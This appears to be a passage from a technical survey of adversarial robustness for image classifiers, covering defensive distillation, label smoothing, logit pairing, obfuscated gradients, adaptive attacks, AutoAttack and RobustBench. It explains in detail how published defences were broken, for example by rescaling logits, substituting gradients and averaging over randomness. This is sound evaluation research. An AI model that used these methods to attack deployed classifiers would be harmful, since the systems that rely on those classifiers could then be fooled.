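At deployment the temperature returns to 1, so the logits 400, 100 and 0 go into the softmax undivided. The probability of cat is now about 10⁻¹³⁰ and that of ship about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both to zero and gives airplane exactly 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class minus its target. Here that is 1 − 1 for airplane and 0 − 0 for the others, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. If the attacker divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, the probabilities return to 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the gradient is no longer zero. The deployed student is more confident than an ordinary network, although the defence was meant to make it less confident.

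The larger logits don't move the wrong answers further away either. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give a formula for the smallest L∞ change that turns class y into class k, assuming that the network is linear near the image:

ε ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator adds up how fast each input number can close that gap. With a gap of 3 and a denominator of 154, the attacker needs a change of about 0.02, or 5/255. Multiplying every logit by 100 makes the gap 300 and the denominator 15,400, so the required change stays at about 5/255.

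### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016). The absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. They then modified the attack that distillation had stopped, mainly by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient. They also simplified the rule for choosing which pixel to alter. Against the distilled network, the modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change more pixels. They acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

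An attacker could also try skipping the softmax and using the gradients of the logits. One version of the original attack does this, but it fails on distilled networks for a different reason. It weights all logit changes equally, even though raising a logit from −100 to −90 has no visible effect on the output and lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 has a huge one. Distillation magnifies the irrelevant changes along with the rest, so the attack fails to alter pixels that would have worked.

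A month later the same researchers published a more general set of attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the smallest change that also lowers the penalty

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z(x′)ᵢ − z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here t is the class that the attacker wants, and κ sets how far its logit must lead all the others. The penalty compares only the leading logits and never passes through the softmax, so it works whether the logits are 4 and 1 or 400 and 100. They built one version of the attack for each of three measures of change, and every version succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The average change needed to reach a randomly chosen class was:

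| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ distance | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had to make changes nearly twice as large by two of the three measures. But the L∞ change needed was still only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature was almost uncorrelated with the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example (−0.05).

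Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples built on an ordinary network fooled the distilled one every time when κ was set to 40, which made the ordinary network very confident in the wrong class. For transfer between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. FGSM still fails on distilled networks even when the logits are divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

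### The revised version

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledge that the original method masked gradients and that attackers could now evade it. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and gives the second network an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. To make the labels, they run the first network on each training image about 20 times, randomly switching off some of its neurons, and measure how much the logits vary. The more the logits vary, the more of the label's probability moves from the correct class to the outlier class. An image whose variance is half the largest in the training set gets 55% for its correct class and 45% for "outlier".

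On MNIST, the revised student classified 97.28% of clean digits correctly and wrongly labelled fewer than 1% as outliers. An ordinary network classified 98.41% correctly. The student recognised or rejected a large share of FGSM examples as long as the L2 change was below 4. Transfer attacks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests less gradient masking than before. Carlini and Wagner's attack could still succeed when κ was between 2 and 2.5. All three attacks tested predated the defence, so none was designed to get around an outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary, and it covered only handwritten digits. This evidence is thin, especially since the earlier version of the method had looked excellent until someone studied how it worked.

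### Label smoothing

Label smoothing does away with the teacher. The trainer simply moves some probability from the correct class to all the classes equally:

smoothed label = hard label − α × (hard label − 1/N)

N is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.82 and every other class gets 0.02. Unlike a teacher's soft labels, these smoothed labels contain no information about which classes resemble each other, but they do limit the network's confidence. With a hard label, the network can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. With this smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.82/0.02), or about 3.7.

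Several researchers reported that label smoothing alone improved robustness. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, found gains against FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack and two others, with no increase in training time. Shafahi and colleagues tried it because they had noticed that adversarial training shrinks the gap between logits but shrinks the gradients even more, so the ratio in their formula rises. They hoped that a network with smaller logit gaps would have smaller gradients too.

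Label smoothing alone did not make a model harder to attack. When Shafahi and colleagues trained an MNIST network with α = 0.2 and no other defence, it classified 99.36% of clean digits correctly but 0.00% under a 40-step PGD attack. Smoothing had shrunk both the gap between the network's logits and the gradients. Defensive distillation had instead scaled both up, and neither method does much to stop an attacker who has the right tools.

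Training with both smoothing and random Gaussian noise on the images gave 77% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 12% for noise alone. The best combination reached 83.60% after a long training run, still well below the 93.20% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, one network trained with heavy smoothing (α = 0.95) and noise appeared to beat adversarial training under 20-step PGD, scoring 53.93% against 45.84%. But when the attack used Carlini and Wagner's loss on the logits, the smoothed network scored only 40.68%, while the adversarially trained one scored 46.90%. Attackers can choose the loss, so a network's robustness should be judged by its lower score.

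Later tests support the same conclusion. According to *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), adversarial examples built on an ordinary network fooled a network trained with heavy label smoothing but not two adversarially trained networks. Smoothing had turned the gradient in a direction that was unhelpful to attackers without removing the network's errors. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one way this can happen. An attack usually tries both to lower the correct logit and to raise a wrong one, and if one of these goals has a much larger gradient, it can misdirect the attack. An attack that pursues the goals separately before combining them avoids this problem. It reduced the accuracy of three published defences that had added label smoothing to adversarial training to 20 to 27 percentage points below their accuracy under PGD.

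A little smoothing may still be useful in adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites earlier work in which moderate smoothing improved robustness and too much reduced it. The same paper also combines one-step adversarial training with smoothing to deliberately produce a network that masks its gradients, showing how misleading robustness measurements can be. However, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports training on extra images labelled by another classifier instead of by people. Smoothing those uncertain labels lowered robust accuracy, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

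### Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing

Label smoothing controls only the differences between logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried penalising the logits themselves. Logit squeezing adds their overall size to the loss:

L(θ, x, y) + β · ‖z(x)‖

Clean logit pairing instead takes two unaltered training images at random, usually of different classes, and penalises the difference between their logits:

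L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖z(x₁) − z(x₂)‖²

Clean logit pairing trains a classifier to give similar logits to two randomly chosen images, which is odd because the images should normally get different answers. Kannan and colleagues included it only as a control experiment and were surprised when it seemed to work. Both this method and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, need noisy training images and add almost no computation. On MNIST, squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD attack, not far behind the 93.2% of adversarial training.

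Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions and attacked them harder. Plots of the loss around individual images showed many small peaks where an ordinary network had a smooth slope. PGD climbs to the nearest peak and stops. So they used larger steps, ran more of them, and started again from many random points. These are the accuracies of their networks under the default attack and under the strongest one, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10:

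| Training method | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, clean labels only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

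On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing had much higher accuracy than adversarial training under the default PGD attack, but lower accuracy under the strongest attack. Squeezing did increase the computation needed to attack the model. The strongest MNIST attack ran 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points, which takes two million gradients for one image, compared with 40 for the default attack. This is feasible on such a small network. CIFAR-10 required much less extra computation, because a single run of 400 steps had already reduced the accuracy of squeezing to 7.0%.

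Shafahi and colleagues used much stronger squeezing, a larger network and a budget of 8/255, so these results don't show whether their defence works. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 52.30% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 49.86% when they ran the attack from nine random starts. Under 1,000 steps it kept 40.94%, which is worse than adversarial training. That is a large drop of 11 points, though they took it as a sign that more steps make little difference. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 37.08% under seven steps to 26.00% under 200, while an adversarially trained network fell only from 20.08% to 16.50%. The squeezed network was still more accurate, but the adversarially trained one had trained on a weak two-step attack.

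### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues' main proposal keeps adversarial training and adds a term that pulls together the logits of each image and its altered version x̃:

J(θ) + λ · (1/m) Σ ‖z(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − z(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾)‖²

J is the usual loss on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and m is the number of images in the batch. The method is similar to TRADES, but compares logits instead of probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to classify an altered picture of a cat as "cat", while pairing also trains it to produce similar logits for the altered picture and the particular picture it was made from.

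Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against an attacker who aims at a specific wrong class with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.6% for label smoothing on a somewhat different network. Training took about six days on 53 graphics cards. The attacks in their tests used at most ten steps.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the released ImageNet model's accuracy to 0.6% and made it predict the class they chose on 98.6% of images. They used an existing attack, PGD, with more steps. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in Kannan and colleagues' own test code already lowered accuracy sharply, and the final attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. The defence had made the loss surface bumpier, so PGD took longer to find the same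 errors. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

Engstrom and colleagues also identified differences from the min–max training of Mądry and colleagues. The paired network trains partly on clean images, and its adversarial examples are designed to produce a chosen wrong class instead of the highest loss. Training therefore never includes even an approximation of the worst change allowed by the budget.

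Pairing did give real robustness in Mosbach and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the classification loss used only clean images, presumably because the pairing term still needs adversarial examples. Adding it to full adversarial training had a tiny benefit or made results worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. The accuracy of a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for the same dataset fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

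### Soft labels inside adversarial training

Soft labels work better when the network also trains on adversarial examples. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, start from the observation that many training images are ambiguous. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and two of its classes are "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A hard label for such an image is partly wrong. Their method, low-temperature distillation, trains a teacher in the ordinary way and uses its probabilities in place of the hard labels in TRADES:

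L(f(x), teacher's probabilities at temperature τ) + λ · D(p(x), p(x′))

Only the teacher's temperature changes. The student trains and runs at T = 1, so its logits keep their normal size and the rounding problem of defensive distillation doesn't arise. Under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, Chen and Lee reported these gains over earlier networks of the same design. (AWP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.)

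| Dataset and earlier method | Earlier accuracy | With soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.08% | 55.09% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 56.17% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 28.86% | 31.13% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 38.14% | 42.08% |

The gains are modest, but clean accuracy fell little or not at all, and on CIFAR-100 it rose by four points. Raising the teacher's temperature had a small effect. The CIFAR-10 network reached 54.38% with the teacher at τ = 1, and the best setting, τ = 5, added only 0.7 points. The earlier figures come from a public leaderboard, so some of the improvement may reflect other differences in training.

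Setting the temperature too high can eliminate robustness. At τ = 12, robust accuracy was 43.85%, and at τ = 15 it was 0.00%, even though the network classified 94.72% of clean images correctly. The teacher's labels had become almost uniform. Chen and Lee saw nearly 100% accuracy against the attack used in training, so gradient masking had returned, this time from a different cause.

### When a robust teacher makes a worse student

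Chen and Lee's teacher has no resistance to attack of its own. Adversarial distillation uses a large, adversarially trained teacher and tries to pass its robustness on to a smaller student, which would suit phones and other devices that can't run a large network. In outline, the loss is

(1 − α) · L(student, correct label) + α · KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities on x′)

where α sets the balance between the correct label and the teacher. Researchers have kept adjusting this recipe. *DARD* (2025) takes soft labels from the teacher for both the clean and the altered image, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the approach to networks whose robustness one can prove.

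One would expect the best teacher to produce the best student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same small student, a ResNet-18, and a range of published teachers. Four of the results, all under AutoAttack:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 94-layer network | 73.71% | 44.07% |
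| 70-layer network | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| 28-layer network | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| 34-layer network trained with low-temperature distillation | 56.94% | 52.21% |

The weakest teacher produced the strongest student. The teachers' confidence explains this better than the difference in size between teacher and student, which earlier researchers had blamed, because the smallest teacher's student did worst. The 94-layer and 28-layer teachers were nearly certain of the correct class even on images that the student's attacker had altered, so their soft labels were close to hard labels. Their students' robust accuracy peaked and then fell by 5 to 7 points as training went on, while the other two students lost 0.2 points or less. Chen and Lee's network had learned from soft labels, which may be why it was such a good teacher.

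To test this explanation, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct hard label into the 70-layer teacher's output. As they added more, the student's answers under attack depended more on which training images it had seen, and its robustness declined more late in training. They then designed a method that gives less weight to training images where the student's adversarial examples have no effect on the teacher. The method improved accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

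In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) traced the harm from confident, correct labels to particular training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds, and tested each at its most robust point in training. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. The number was 8,979 for a smaller architecture and 1,559 for a much larger one. A small network can't represent whatever makes these images robustly recognisable, though a large teacher often can, so the images are not simply mislabelled.

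In a simplified case with two classes, suppose the student can find no robust feature in an image, so it gives each class 50%. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's output is its own probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher also gives 50%, the slope is zero and training on that image doesn't change the student. If the teacher gives 99%, the slope is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student towards an answer it can't reach through robust features. The student can still lower the loss by memorising the random noise in that image. Lee and Chung proved that in a two-layer network this memorised noise eventually overwhelms the robust features the student had learned from other images. Their proof assumes a student that cannot detect the missing feature at all, which is cruder than any real network, but their experiments on real images followed the same pattern.

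Defenders can use this result to choose a teacher before they train the student. They can measure how uncertain each candidate is on the images that the student's design can't learn robustly, and prefer one that is more uncertain, even if another scores higher under attack.

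## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

Defensive distillation and logit pairing both looked strong until they were tested with different attacks. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one within the budget. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. The bound can be very loose if all the attacks are older than the defence, because the designer may have adjusted the defence until it stopped those attacks without making it robust to others.

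### Attacks built for the defence

Athalye and colleagues ask for an adaptive attack, which is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and limited only by the stated threat model. A threat model sets out what the attacker knows and may change. Other people can test a claim such as "90% accuracy for L∞ changes up to 0.031, against an attacker with full access". If the designers modify the defence afterwards, they need a new adaptive attack.

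Designers may assume that some details stay secret, but Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model at least lets the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm, and query the model. They also object to artificial limits on computation. If an adversarial example takes one second to find on one model and ten seconds on another, they count the two as equally robust. This standard is stricter than one based on how much computation an attack needs, but the two rarely conflict in practice, since ten times a tiny amount of computation is still tiny.

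Testers who run several attacks should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their designers had all claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design and comes in three kinds.

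A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because a step in the defence has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so this small change has no effect and the slope is zero.

A stochastic gradient comes from randomness at test time. One defence randomly resized every image and added a random border before classifying it, so the gradient for one size and border was a poor guide to the gradient for another.

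Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in. The gradient is then a product of many factors, which tends to become extremely small or large. For example, a hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰. PixelDefend has this problem because it uses a generative model to move each image, step by step, towards a more probable one before classifying it.

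None of this removes the errors, so the attacker only needs a substitute for the lost gradient. Software normally computes a gradient by running the image forward through the network and then working backwards through the layers. Athalye and colleagues left the forward run unchanged and replaced the blocked step with a smooth approximation on the way back. Many defences try to clean up the image first, and a good clean-up barely changes it, so the approximation can treat that step's output as equal to its input. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong each time but good enough for an attack that takes many steps. For randomized defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

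| Defence | Type of gradient | Accuracy reported by designers | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image clean-up, ImageNet | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced the resizing defence had dismissed an attack that averages over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences. The seventh, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly under attack. It works much like PixelDefend, and they showed that its principle offers no protection. Flaws in its implementation happened to stop the attack that should have worked best.

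### Why adversarial training held

The other two defences both used adversarial training, and neither did worse than its designers had claimed. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues believe it doesn't obfuscate its gradients, because gradient attacks work on it in the normal way and succeed on about half of the images. Mądry and colleagues had themselves run the standard checks for gradient masking. Networks trained on one-step FGSM examples do mask their gradients, so adding adversarial examples to the training data is not enough, and the protection seems to come from training against a strong attack. The claim for cascade adversarial training was much weaker. It kept about 15% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70%.

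Adding a defence that obfuscates gradients to adversarial training can make the model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under an adaptive attack, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The training examples came from an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

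### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is not working properly:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck on a local peak of the loss.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and also has the gradient. If the gradient makes the attack worse, it must be misleading.
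- An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100%. When colour values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey. No classifier can tell these apart, so one that still scores well is defeating the search for adversarial examples.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Random changes mostly cancel out, so even 100,000 random tries should not beat a working gradient.
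- A larger budget doesn't increase success. Every change that a small budget allows is also within a larger one.

The published tests of thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them doesn't show that a test is good. Resistance to transfer attacks is especially weak evidence that a defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

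### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 most designers had accepted the argument for adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

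The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how the new defence differed.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to hide its gradient. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps when the input changes by less than 0.1%. The gradient describes only the tiny flat area between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from the reported 13.1% to 0% for a normally trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. The defence had cancelled nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. It did increase the computation needed for an attack, to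 about two million evaluations of the network per image, but that is feasible for a network of this size.

A careful test can fail without any warning sign, as it did for another defence, which adds random noise to each input and rejects the input if the logits shift too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at ε = 8/255. It catches standard attacks easily because they produce unusual results. PGD makes the model far too confident in the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the prediction back. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image so that its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they also averaged over the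 noise, it caught none, even though it rejects some clean images by mistake.

The designers' own attack already averaged over the noise, which should have been enough for a randomized defence. But its objective was still to maximise confidence in the wrong class, so more computation could not have helped.

Complicated defences are harder to test but not necessarily harder to break. A "generative classifier" combined three networks, four scores, random sampling and a detector. Its designers found that an L∞ budget of 0.5 on MNIST did not reduce accuracy to zero, which is one of the warning signs. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the model gave different answers to the same picture and misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore keep submitting the same picture until the model got it wrong. At a 5% error rate, 14 tries give a better than even chance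 of a wrong answer. Another defence ended by taking the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result, which should change nothing. Rounding errors in this step ruined the gradient, and the defence failed once Tramèr and colleagues removed the step.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody had tested the thirteen defences well enough to show a benefit, not that the ideas behind them were worthless. They also found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

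### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence makes results hard to compare, because one research group may try harder than another. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a common minimum test. Scionis, Melis and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) as the de facto standard. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far, so nobody has to choose a step size.
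2. Auto-PGD with a loss based on a ratio of logits.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. The Square attack, which alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help. It reads the model's scores and uses no gradient, so it can catch some defences that mask theirs.

The ratio in the second attack is

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

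where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, it is −3/4. For the inflated logits of a distilled network, 400, 100 and 0, it is −300/400, which is the same. An attacker who uses this loss therefore doesn't need to know that the defender has scaled the logits.

AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify, so weak models take less computation to test. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack needed between 183 and 7,566 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

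RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It fixes the perturbation budget for each dataset, for example 8/255 (L∞) or 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10. It excludes models that have generally zero gradients, give random answers, or run an optimisation loop to classify an image. These exclusions roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient, so they keep out the defences that a fixed test would be most likely to overrate. If a stronger adaptive attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard can show the lower figure.

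### What a fixed test misses

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one budget. Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes for four images are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 10/255.

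They combined several such attacks into ensembles (of attacks, here, rather than of defending models). They used 17 published models to decide how many queries each attack should get, and tested the result on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles found these results at the standard budgets:

| Norm | Average difference from AutoAttack | Models where the ensemble was at least as strong |
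|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.2 points weaker | 5 of 13 |
| L2 | 1.5 points stronger | 13 of 13 |
| L1 | 0.6 points stronger | 10 of 13 |

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. AutoAttack works well for L∞ changes, which researchers study most, but it can noticeably overestimate a model's robustness to other kinds of change. One ImageNet model had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack's L2 test but 15.5% under the ensemble.

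The choice of budget matters more. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, two models scored 67.8% under AutoAttack and another scored 66.5%, but that model was the most robust of the 20 across the whole range of budgets.

The same model did badly under a different norm. Its accuracy was 9.1% against attacks with an L1 budget of 12, which is enough to switch 12 colour values from 0 to 1. The model had been trained against small changes spread over the whole image and was much less robust to large changes in a few places. A defender who doesn't know what kind of change to expect would learn little from its L∞ score.

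Curves also let testers reject a weak defence with fewer queries. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, further testing can't put it ahead. However, all the new method's attacks use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it would overrate a defence that masks gradients. AutoAttack has some protection against this because it includes the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients. Neither test adapts to a particular defence, so a defence that scores well on either still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

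### AI agents that break defences

AI agents have started to tailor attacks to individual defences, which Tramèr and colleagues thought could not be automated. In 2025 the best agent broke 30% of the published defences in the AutoAdvExBench benchmark. Agents did much better on simplified versions written as exercises, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty comes from untidy research code rather than from finding the weakness.

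Many defences survive for years because the few people who know how to attack them are busy with other work. Even an agent that succeeds 30% of the time weakens this protection, because it can attack dozens of defences using little of experts' time. Designers can also run agents against their own defences before publishing them. If an agent fails to break a defence, that still proves no more than any other failed attack.

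### Which defences have held up

In its 2025 taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues judged that three classes of defence had proved resilient:

- Adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy and makes training expensive.
- Randomized smoothing, which classifies by the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input. It gives a provable guarantee, but typically only for some of the test images, and it also lowers accuracy.
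- Formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that no change within the budget can alter the answer. It avoids the problem of weak attacks altogether, but it needs a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some of the operations that networks use.

Neither distillation nor label smoothing is on the list. Vassilev and colleagues also report that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

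*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise reports that adversarial training has held up in adaptive tests but scales poorly to larger models and doesn't generalise to kinds of attack absent from training. The paper finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

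In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. On 9 November Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition of their taxonomy, with comments due by 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The 2025 list remains NIST's latest final assessment until it completes the new edition.

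## How robust does adversarial training make image classifiers, and what limits it?

The best adversarially trained networks classify about 74% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255. RobustBench's top-ranked network, trained by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, has 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% and 0.0%. Adversarial training makes networks much more robust, but attackers can still get a wrong answer on about a quarter of the images, in a ten-class task that ordinary networks have almost solved.

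On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255, but there are 1,000 classes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a giant vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It classifies 83.9% of clean images correctly and 71.0% under L∞ attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), Swin-L, one of the strongest models that RobustBench distributes, scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack, using a sample of 1,000 images.

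### Where the gains came from

These are some of the steps on CIFAR-10, with RobustBench's figures for each. The numbers in a network's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard design.

| Year | What was new | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
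| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better diffusion model | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a better balance of size and data | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

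Data made the largest difference. The 2020 network reached 57.14% when trained without extra photographs, nearly nine points less than with them. Larger networks also helped. With the same 100 million generated images, robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small ResNet-18, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. Even the ResNet-18 did far better than the much larger network of 2017.

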